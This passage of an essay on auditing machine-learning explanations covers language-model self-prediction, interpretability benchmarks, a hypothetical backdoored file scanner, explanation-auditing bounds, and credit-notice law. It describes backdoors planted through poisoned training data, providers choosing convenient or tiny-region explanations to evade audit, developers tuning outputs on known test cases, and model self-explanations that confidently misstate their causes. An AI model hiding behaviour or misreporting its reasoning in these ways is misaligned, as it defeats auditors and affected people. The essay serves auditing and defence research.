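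Training also helped with planted hints, even though the training hadn't included any. In one test, a user described a dispute, gave an opinion about who was at fault, and asked for the model's view. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that its answer would change without the user's opinion. After training, it said so for 82% of the answers that would have changed and 9% of those that wouldn't. The rates for Opus were 67% and 12%.

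The larger model improved less in the same test, from recognising none of the changed answers to recognising 11%, with no false alarms. An auditor who relied on its self-reports would still miss most of the changed answers.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict itself better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and a similar-sized Llama model to predict each other, using the same data that each had been trained on to predict itself. Each model was predicted as well by the other as by itself, so the improvement from training didn't seem to come from special access to the model's own workings. Earlier studies disagree about this, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such access might appear only with more training. For now, an auditor with enough experimental data could train her own predictor and wouldn't need the provider's model to describe itself.

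The models did worse when they had to explain their behaviour freely. After separate training on written explanations, the larger model became better at recognising when a hint had decided its answer, but the smaller one didn't. The researchers then gave both models' explanations to other language models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which had already done well without explanations. The explanations' specific, confident claims were often false.

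Training a model to describe itself could also change the behaviour it describes. In a small experiment, a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour nearly unchanged, though it didn't improve the predictions. So a developer could probably add self-prediction late in training without altering the product.

### Why the results differ

Planted behaviours may leave a kind of evidence that natural ones don't. For example, a model trained to keep a secret word may have that word active in its internals when nothing in the prompt mentions it, so an auditor only has to notice a concept unrelated to the prompt. In CHIVE, by contrast, the cause is usually visible in the prompt, like the parameter names `max` and `min`, and the difficulty is working out which part of it matters.

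This explanation fits most of the results, but the distinction between planted and natural behaviour can't account for all of them. Pando's rules were planted too, and the sparse autoencoders still failed there. In both Pando and CHIVE, the correct answer is a relation between the prompt and the output, not an out-of-place concept. The tools seem better at revealing which concepts are present than what the model does with them.

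Gradients estimate what would happen if an input changed. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change the model's activations, such as steering and patching, because using them comes close to running the experiment that the predictor has to forecast. Gradients don't require changing activations, but they weren't tested either. CHIVE therefore can't show whether the uplift found in Pando extends to natural behaviour, which would be useful to test.

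But the ability to intervene isn't enough. In AuditBench, one kind of steering was among the two best internal tools, while steering towards honesty was harmful.

The auditors' tasks also differed. In AuditBench, the auditor must come up with the right idea, and a rough clue is enough because the auditor gets ten guesses. The predictor in CHIVE judges an idea that someone else has already proposed. A tool that supplies leads could therefore do well in AuditBench and be useless in CHIVE.

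Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors need much help finding leads. They gave older Claude models only descriptions of four behaviours whose causes researchers had identified with natural-language autoencoders. The models' first three guesses included the correct cause at least 60% of the time. However, the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and may have made them easier to guess.

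They also expect that a leading model could nearly always find the rough cause of a strange behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. That seems plausible when someone has already seen the behaviour, but an auditor who has never seen the scanner's exception operate has no reason to guess one particular odd string. If an attacker trained such an exception into a language model, a tool might find traces of the string even on prompts that don't contain it. The auditor could then add the string to a flagged file and see whether the flag disappears, without having to trust the tool's output any further.

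### Whether prediction is the right standard

All of these tests assume that a good explanation should help someone predict or identify a model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues defend a version of this view, arguing that interpretability claims should meet the standards of other sciences. The claims should be possible to disprove, hold up when repeated on other inputs, and predict something new. They rate sparse autoencoders, concept bottlenecks, attention maps and probes, and find that none meets all three standards.

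Prediction is the most demanding of the three. In their translation example, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the "doctor" and "male" readings of the neuron lead to different predictions only for new cases, such as a female doctor or a man in another job. A researcher can find out which reading is wrong by checking one of these cases, whereas debating which is more plausible might never settle the question.

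An auditor who can run the model could make an edit and observe the effect instead of predicting it, and CHIVE's experiments cost only about one or two dollars per behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues accept this point but defend their prediction test as a proxy. They argue that developers most need interpretability where no edit can provide the answer, for example when they want to know whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected a test. Nobody can score a tool directly on such cases, but a tool that fails on cases with known answers deserves less trust on the others. This argument is reasonable, but it applies better to tools that explain behaviour than to tools that search for hidden concepts. A tool might reliably detect a silent suspicion and still be poor at predicting the effects of renaming a parameter.

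Good predictions also don't guarantee a good explanation. The trained Qwen models often predicted correctly with a single word, "yes" or "no", from which a person learns nothing about why. The score also depends on the predictor. The same written explanations raised the scores of weak predictors and lowered those of strong ones.

High average uplift is not necessary either. An explanation that mentions the scanner's mark improves predictions on random files by at most 0.025 percentage points over one that mentions only the macro and the script. But if the auditor adds the mark to flagged files, predictions based on the fuller explanation are always right, and those based on the shorter one are always wrong. Prediction is therefore a good standard if the auditor tests each explanation on the inputs where its claims matter. An explanation that mentions the mark shows her which inputs to test.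 If the explanation omits the mark, she has no reason to test flagged files with the mark added, so the explanation will probably pass her tests.

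## Checking the explanations a provider supplies

An auditor often can't compute explanations herself, so she gets them, along with the decisions, from the company that runs the model. That company has an interest in what she concludes. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, would rather the applicant didn't contest the refusal. The bank also chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings. Researchers have built biased models whose explanations hid the bias, so an explanation isn't trustworthy just because a well-known method produced it.

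### Choosing a convenient explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations of single decisions are useful in cooperative settings but pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones. A setting is cooperative when everyone involved wants the most informative explanation, as when a developer debugs her own model. It is adversarial when the two sides want different things, as when a bank explains a refusal to the applicant.

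People want explanations mainly to decide whether to trust a system, to contest a decision or to do better next time. An explanation helps with these only if it is correct. A human expert who will deal with us again has a reason to explain herself truthfully, because we might eventually discover that she hasn't. But a refused applicant usually gets one explanation and can't test it.

A complicated model also has no single correct explanation that an applicant could hold the bank to, so the bank can choose among defensible explanations without lying. Bordt and colleagues ran four standard methods on the same prediction from an income model. SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest. Counterfactuals leave even more choice, since they found more than 100 different ones for each person in a public German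 credit dataset with 20 features.

The choice of model also affects the explanations. On a medical dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a tree-based model also worked for a logistic regression. A bank could train several equally accurate models and deploy the one with the most convenient explanations. An auditor would struggle to object, since picking one accurate model over another is an ordinary engineering decision.

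Bordt and colleagues conclude that nobody can resolve this ambiguity, which seems too strong for the choice of explanation method. A Shapley value is either right or wrong once someone fixes the comparison. A regulator could therefore remove much of the bank's freedom by prescribing the method, its settings and the reference data in advance, though prescribing the model itself would be much harder.

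Their other main argument is that an auditor has to be able to query the model to find out whether the explanations have anything to do with it. But if she can do that, she can ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for instance by measuring how often it refuses each group in a dataset she chose. Access to the source code and training data would let her rule out outright manipulation, but it wouldn't tell her which of several reasonable explanations is correct.

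This is convincing when the auditor already knows what to test. Earlier sections also suggested using explanations to find problems that nobody has thought of, but a provider has little reason to supply explanations that reveal its own faults. Even Yadav and colleagues' shortcut, which uses one counterfactual to settle whether a linear classifier uses a feature, assumes that the provider is truthful. The shortcut needs the nearest counterfactual, and although the auditor can confirm with one query that the stated change reverses the decision, she can't as easily confirm that no smaller change would.

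### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

Some auditors can't query the model. A campaign group might instead collect decisions and explanations from thousands of applicants and look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) work out how much data this would take.

The auditor has a random sample of inputs, with the model's yes-or-no output and an explanation for each. An explanation at $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model $f$ inside that region. Anchors have this form, with a $g_x$ that gives the same output everywhere in the region. Gradients and LIME also fit if one reads them as linear models that hold near the input. Shapley values don't fit, because it isn't clear which region they describe.

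The local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which the simple classifier is wrong:

$$L(x) = P_{x'}\big(g_x(x') \ne f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\big).$$

The auditor decides how much local loss she will accept, $\gamma$, and tries to estimate the share of explanations that exceed it:

$$L_\gamma = P_x\big(L(x) \ge \gamma\big).$$

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to the average local loss because an average can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

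For a flagged file, the scanner's provider might supply the anchor "any file with a macro and a script gets flagged". This rule is right for 99.9% of the files it covers, so the local loss is 0.1%. An auditor who accepts a loss of up to 1% would pass this explanation even though it omits the exception. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that a low loss is necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation.

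#### Why small regions are hard to check

The auditor can check an explanation only against other cases that fall inside its region. If the region covers a fraction $\lambda$ of the population, a sample of $n$ cases contains about $n\lambda$ of them. The scanner's anchor covers a quarter of all files, so a sample of 400 would include about 100 that it covers. If a lender's explanation covers one applicant in a million, even 100,000 records will probably contain no other applicant to compare with.

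The lower bound makes this precise. Let $\lambda$ now be the size of the smallest region that the explanations use, and let $\epsilon$ be the larger of the two error margins that the auditor allows, one on $\gamma$ and one on the final estimate. For any auditing procedure and nearly any continuous distribution of inputs, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor gets the wrong answer at least a third of the time if

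$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\, \lambda^{1 - c_1 \epsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small $\epsilon$, the data she needs grows roughly as $1/\lambda$.

One might hope to get around this by combining weak evidence from many regions. The proof rules that out by constructing two kinds of model that receive identical explanations. In one kind, about half of the explanations exceed the acceptable loss, and in the other kind slightly more than half do. A handful of points from any one region gives no information about which kind the auditor faces. At least 5/6 of the time, her sample leaves each possibility with a probability of at least 2/5. No single estimate is accurate for both, so she is wrong with probability at least

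$$\tfrac56 \times \tfrac25 = \tfrac13.$$

Large regions do make checking possible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a procedure that splits the sample in two and uses the second half to check the explanations in the first. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\, \gamma^2 \epsilon_1^2}$$

points, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the margins on $\gamma$ and on the estimate.

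Even an honest provider may need small regions. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different output from the other two. A linear explanation at a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one point in a billion. A dishonest provider can also shrink its regions deliberately. In the extreme case, the region contains only the applicant, and the explanation is perfectly accurate but she learns nothing from it beyond the decision she already has.

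#### What the bound leaves open

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that people without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy. But their own procedure suggests that if a model reads a few columns of a table and its explanations are broad rules, a large enough group of applicants could check whether the rules match the decisions.

The auditor in the theorem also can't choose her inputs. If she could, and the provider had told her the exact region the explanation covers, she could generate realistic inputs inside it and query the model only on those. If 299 random ones all agreed with the explanation, she could be 95% confident that the local loss was below 1%, since $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on the size of the region. But she would need to know what realistic inputs in the region look like, and many explanations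 don't come with a stated region.

The theorem doesn't cover auditors with white-box access either. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest such access as the way forward, but they don't analyse how much an auditor would need or whether she would succeed. She might not, because complexity results show that, for neural networks, checking that a set of features is sufficient can be intractable even with all the weights.

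### The case for more access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should get both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which includes the training data, source code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

Much of their case concerns the search for failures. With gradients, an auditor can adjust an input step by step towards one that makes the model fail. Many black-box attacks do the same thing more slowly, using large numbers of queries to estimate gradients that a white-box auditor could compute directly. She can also alter the model's activations, which may reveal a backdoor whose trigger would be hard to find by searching over inputs, and fine-tune the model on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability that the developer trained away comes back.

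Access to the model's internals might also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. With black-box tests, an auditor can only collect conversations in which it didn't. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could predict from the activations whether the user had described herself as liberal or conservative. This is true in principle, but an auditor can train only some of the possible classifiers, and those that fail may have missed the information.

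Evidence since 2024 for the interpretability part of this argument has been mixed. In the AuditBench and Pando experiments, most tools that read a model's internals helped auditors little or not at all, although gradient-based methods helped in Pando. The arguments about searching for failures, fine-tuning and training data don't depend on those tools.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box access. It argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, since querying a model is easy and the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the version the public uses and the developer hasn't prepared for the test. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's outputs on them without fixing the underlying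 flaw. Their argument that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit is compatible with treating it as a minimum.

#### Objections from developers

Developers' most serious objection is that the model could leak, which would let competitors copy it and criminals use it without safeguards. Developers also have less respectable reasons to refuse, since a thorough audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to lawsuits. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that testing inputs and outputs would always verify a system's performance better than direct access to its source code, according to Casper and colleagues, who call the claim unsubstantiated.

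They propose three kinds of safeguard:

- The developer keeps the model on its own servers and runs the auditor's code on it. The auditor might first develop that code on a mock version of the model.
- The auditor works at the developer's offices in a secure room, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
- Contracts and laws impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

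The first option is difficult because an auditor who never sees the weights might still be able to reconstruct them from some of the numbers she requests. Somebody would have to settle disputes over which requests are safe, and Casper and colleagues describe designing a system for this as an open problem. It is also unclear whether a company could enforce its rules on visiting auditors as well as it does on employees without legal backing.

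They acknowledge that access doesn't guarantee a good audit, since a developer that chooses and pays the auditor may get a favourable report anyway. They also want audit reports to state what access the auditor had, because "we found no backdoor" is much weaker evidence from someone who could only send queries.

### Looking for the scanner's exception

The file scanner shows how much these kinds of access can matter. Suppose the auditor knows nothing about the mark and receives random files along with the scanner's decisions. The exception changes the outcome for only one file in 4,000, so the probability that $n$ random files include no such file is $(1 - 1/4000)^n$. To get this down to 5%, she needs

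$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1/4000)} \approx 11{,}982,$$

or about 12,000 files. On average, a sample of that size contains 3,000 files with a macro and a script, of which the scanner passes three.

The auditor then has to notice that those three are odd and find out what they have in common. The provider's explanations may not help her. Suppose the provider computes Shapley values with a reference input that has only the mark. For a file with all three features, every mixture of the file and the reference carries the mark, so the score is always 0 and all three features get an attribution of 0. These attributions are calculated correctly, but the auditor can't learn from them why the file passed.

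The calculation also assumes that the files are chosen at random. If the provider selects them, it can leave out every marked file, and a larger sample won't help. A rarer exception would require far more files. If it applied only to files containing two odd strings, each found in one file in 1,000, the auditor would need about 12 million.

If she can choose her own queries, she needs only three. She changes each feature of one flagged file in turn, and adding the mark reveals the exception. This works because the list of features already includes the mark. A scanner that reads raw bytes has no such list, so the mark could be any string, and there are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters alone.

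White-box access could narrow that search. Someone who read the single-neuron scanner's formula would see that the mark reduces the score, even if an attacker had flattened the scanner's gradient. But in a large network, the same effect might be spread over thousands of weights that nobody can read this way.

The training data might be more useful. If an attacker created the exception by slipping mislabelled files into the data, the auditor could find all the training files that contain a macro and a script but are labelled "harmless", and list the strings they share. If a developer added the mark as a whitelist entry, the source code or documentation might record it. None of these would help if someone altered the finished model's weights directly without documenting the change.

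### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Lending is one of the few areas where the law already requires accurate explanations. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, has required US creditors to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. According to Shanklin and colleagues, this requirement is meant to discourage discrimination, since lenders that must explain their decisions are less likely to make them on forbidden grounds. It is also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances.

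Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives its official interpretation of them in *Comment for 1002.9*. Under that interpretation, the lender's reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may name only factors that the system scored and may not leave out any principal reason. The lender has to name the real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the connection with credit risk looks strange.

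The duty is demanding about truth but not about detail. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant hasn't lived at her address for long enough. The rules don't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. They also don't prescribe a way of choosing the reasons. The interpretation gives two examples:

- Name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed.
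- Name the factors on which she scored furthest below the average for all applicants.

Any method with substantially similar results is also acceptable. Both examples assume that each factor has its own score, as on a traditional scorecard. If factors interact, one factor's effect depends on the others, so there may be no separate score to compare.

#### What changed in 2026

In 2022 the CFPB clarified that the duty applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms, but in 2025 it withdrew that guidance and a related 2023 circular. On April 22, 2026, it issued a final rule that changed Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test" and stated that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for a practice that harms a protected group without any intent to discriminate. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows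 Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives July 21, 2026 as the date the rule took effect and adds that courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading of the Act.

The duty to give accurate reasons still applies. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on disparate treatment. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, so whether it occurred depends on the actual grounds for the decision. If the new rule stands, accurate notices may matter more than before, because applicants can no longer use Regulation B to challenge a practice purely for its effects.

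### How a notice can omit the most useful reason

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when a model has interactions. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, use a form of Shapley values that they call Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure, which works as follows:

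1. Group related features into factors that make sense to an applicant, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference profile's score among the factors, using Shapley values.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The score here is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse for the applicant. With ten factors, the method needs 1,024 runs of the model, which a computer can handle easily.

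Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which this procedure produces an awkward notice. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of the available credit) together raise the applicant's log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments raise the log-odds by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, independently of everything else. B-Shap divides the joint effect equally:

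| Factor | B-Shap share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more than correcting either of these. If a mistake in her utilisation record contributed to the refusal, the notice gives her no reason to check that record.

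This can decide whether she gets the loan. Suppose her log-odds are 3.5 above the lender's limit. Correcting the utilisation record alone would get her approved, but removing only the late payments or only the inquiries would not. A notice with four reasons would solve the problem here, but a real model may have many more factors than four reasons can cover.

Ranking factors by the last column instead would cause problems in other cases. Suppose a model adds a penalty of 4 if the applicant has a short history, high utilisation or both, and she has both. Changing only one of them leaves the penalty in place, so each would score 0 and the notice would mention neither. B-Shap would again give each a share of 2. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice give a reason to question B-Shap's ranking but not a rule to replace it, which seems right. A lender could still calculate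 both columns and look closely at any refusal where they disagree.

#### Which approved applicant to compare with

The reasons also depend on the reference profile, even in a model without interactions. In a made-up lender's model, the log-odds rise by 0.05 for each percentage point of utilisation and fall by 0.5 for each year of credit history. An applicant has 90% utilisation and a two-year history. If she is compared with someone who only just passed, with 60% utilisation and an eight-year history, her utilisation adds 1.5 and her shorter history adds 3. If she is compared with a much stronger applicant, with 10% utilisation and a nine-year history, they add 4 and 3.5. The main reason is her history in the first comparison and her utilisation in the second.

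Nair and colleagues allow several kinds of reference, including the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. Their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the approval threshold, because the applicant wants to know why she wasn't approved rather than why she fell short of excellence. The first of the CFPB's two examples supports this preference, but the second compares the applicant with all applicants, so lenders still have a choice of reference.

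*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) likewise notes that, for exact Shapley calculations in general, shares that add up perfectly don't show that the reference was appropriate. It also notes that when credit card features are grouped and the group gets a large share, the applicant still doesn't know whether her balance was too high or her limit too low. A lender generally can't replace the group calculation with the sum of the single features' Shapley values, because the two can differ.

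The applicant receives only the notice. She can't see the reference, the grouping or the reasons that were narrowly left out, so she is in the position Bordt and colleagues describe. A bank examiner who could query the model would be much better off, because she could replace each factor in turn with its reference value, including factors the notice left out, and see which changes reversed the refusal.

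Besides Nair and colleagues' procedure, several companies sell tools that generate reasons for refusals. The research organisation FinRegLab, working with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested such tools in 2023. Shanklin and colleagues note that these tests used different criteria for judging the reasons. A good result in such a test therefore doesn't show that a tool's reasons are the principal ones in the sense of Regulation B.

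### European rights to an explanation

EU law gives people some rights to information about automated decisions, but it is less specific than Regulation B about what an explanation must contain. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A right to an explanation of a particular decision appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding in the way the articles are. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this left the extent of the right unsettled.

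The draft of the EU's AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "users" to interpret their output, but "users" meant the organisations that deploy a system, not the people it makes decisions about. The draft didn't say what interpretation would require technically.

The EU's 2024 AI Act goes further. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, significantly affects them. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

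Regulation B applies only to credit, but it covers decisions made by people as well as by any kind of model, and it requires creditors to give the factors behind a refusal. Article 86 covers many other kinds of decision and requires an explanation of the system's role in the whole procedure, which a list of factors wouldn't describe.

Neither law specifies a test of faithfulness. Regulation B requires accuracy but gives no method for measuring it for a model with interactions, and Article 86 sets no measure at all. A lender could show an auditor a high score on comprehensiveness, sufficiency or any other measure, and the auditor couldn't tell from either text whether that was the right measure or how high the score had to be.
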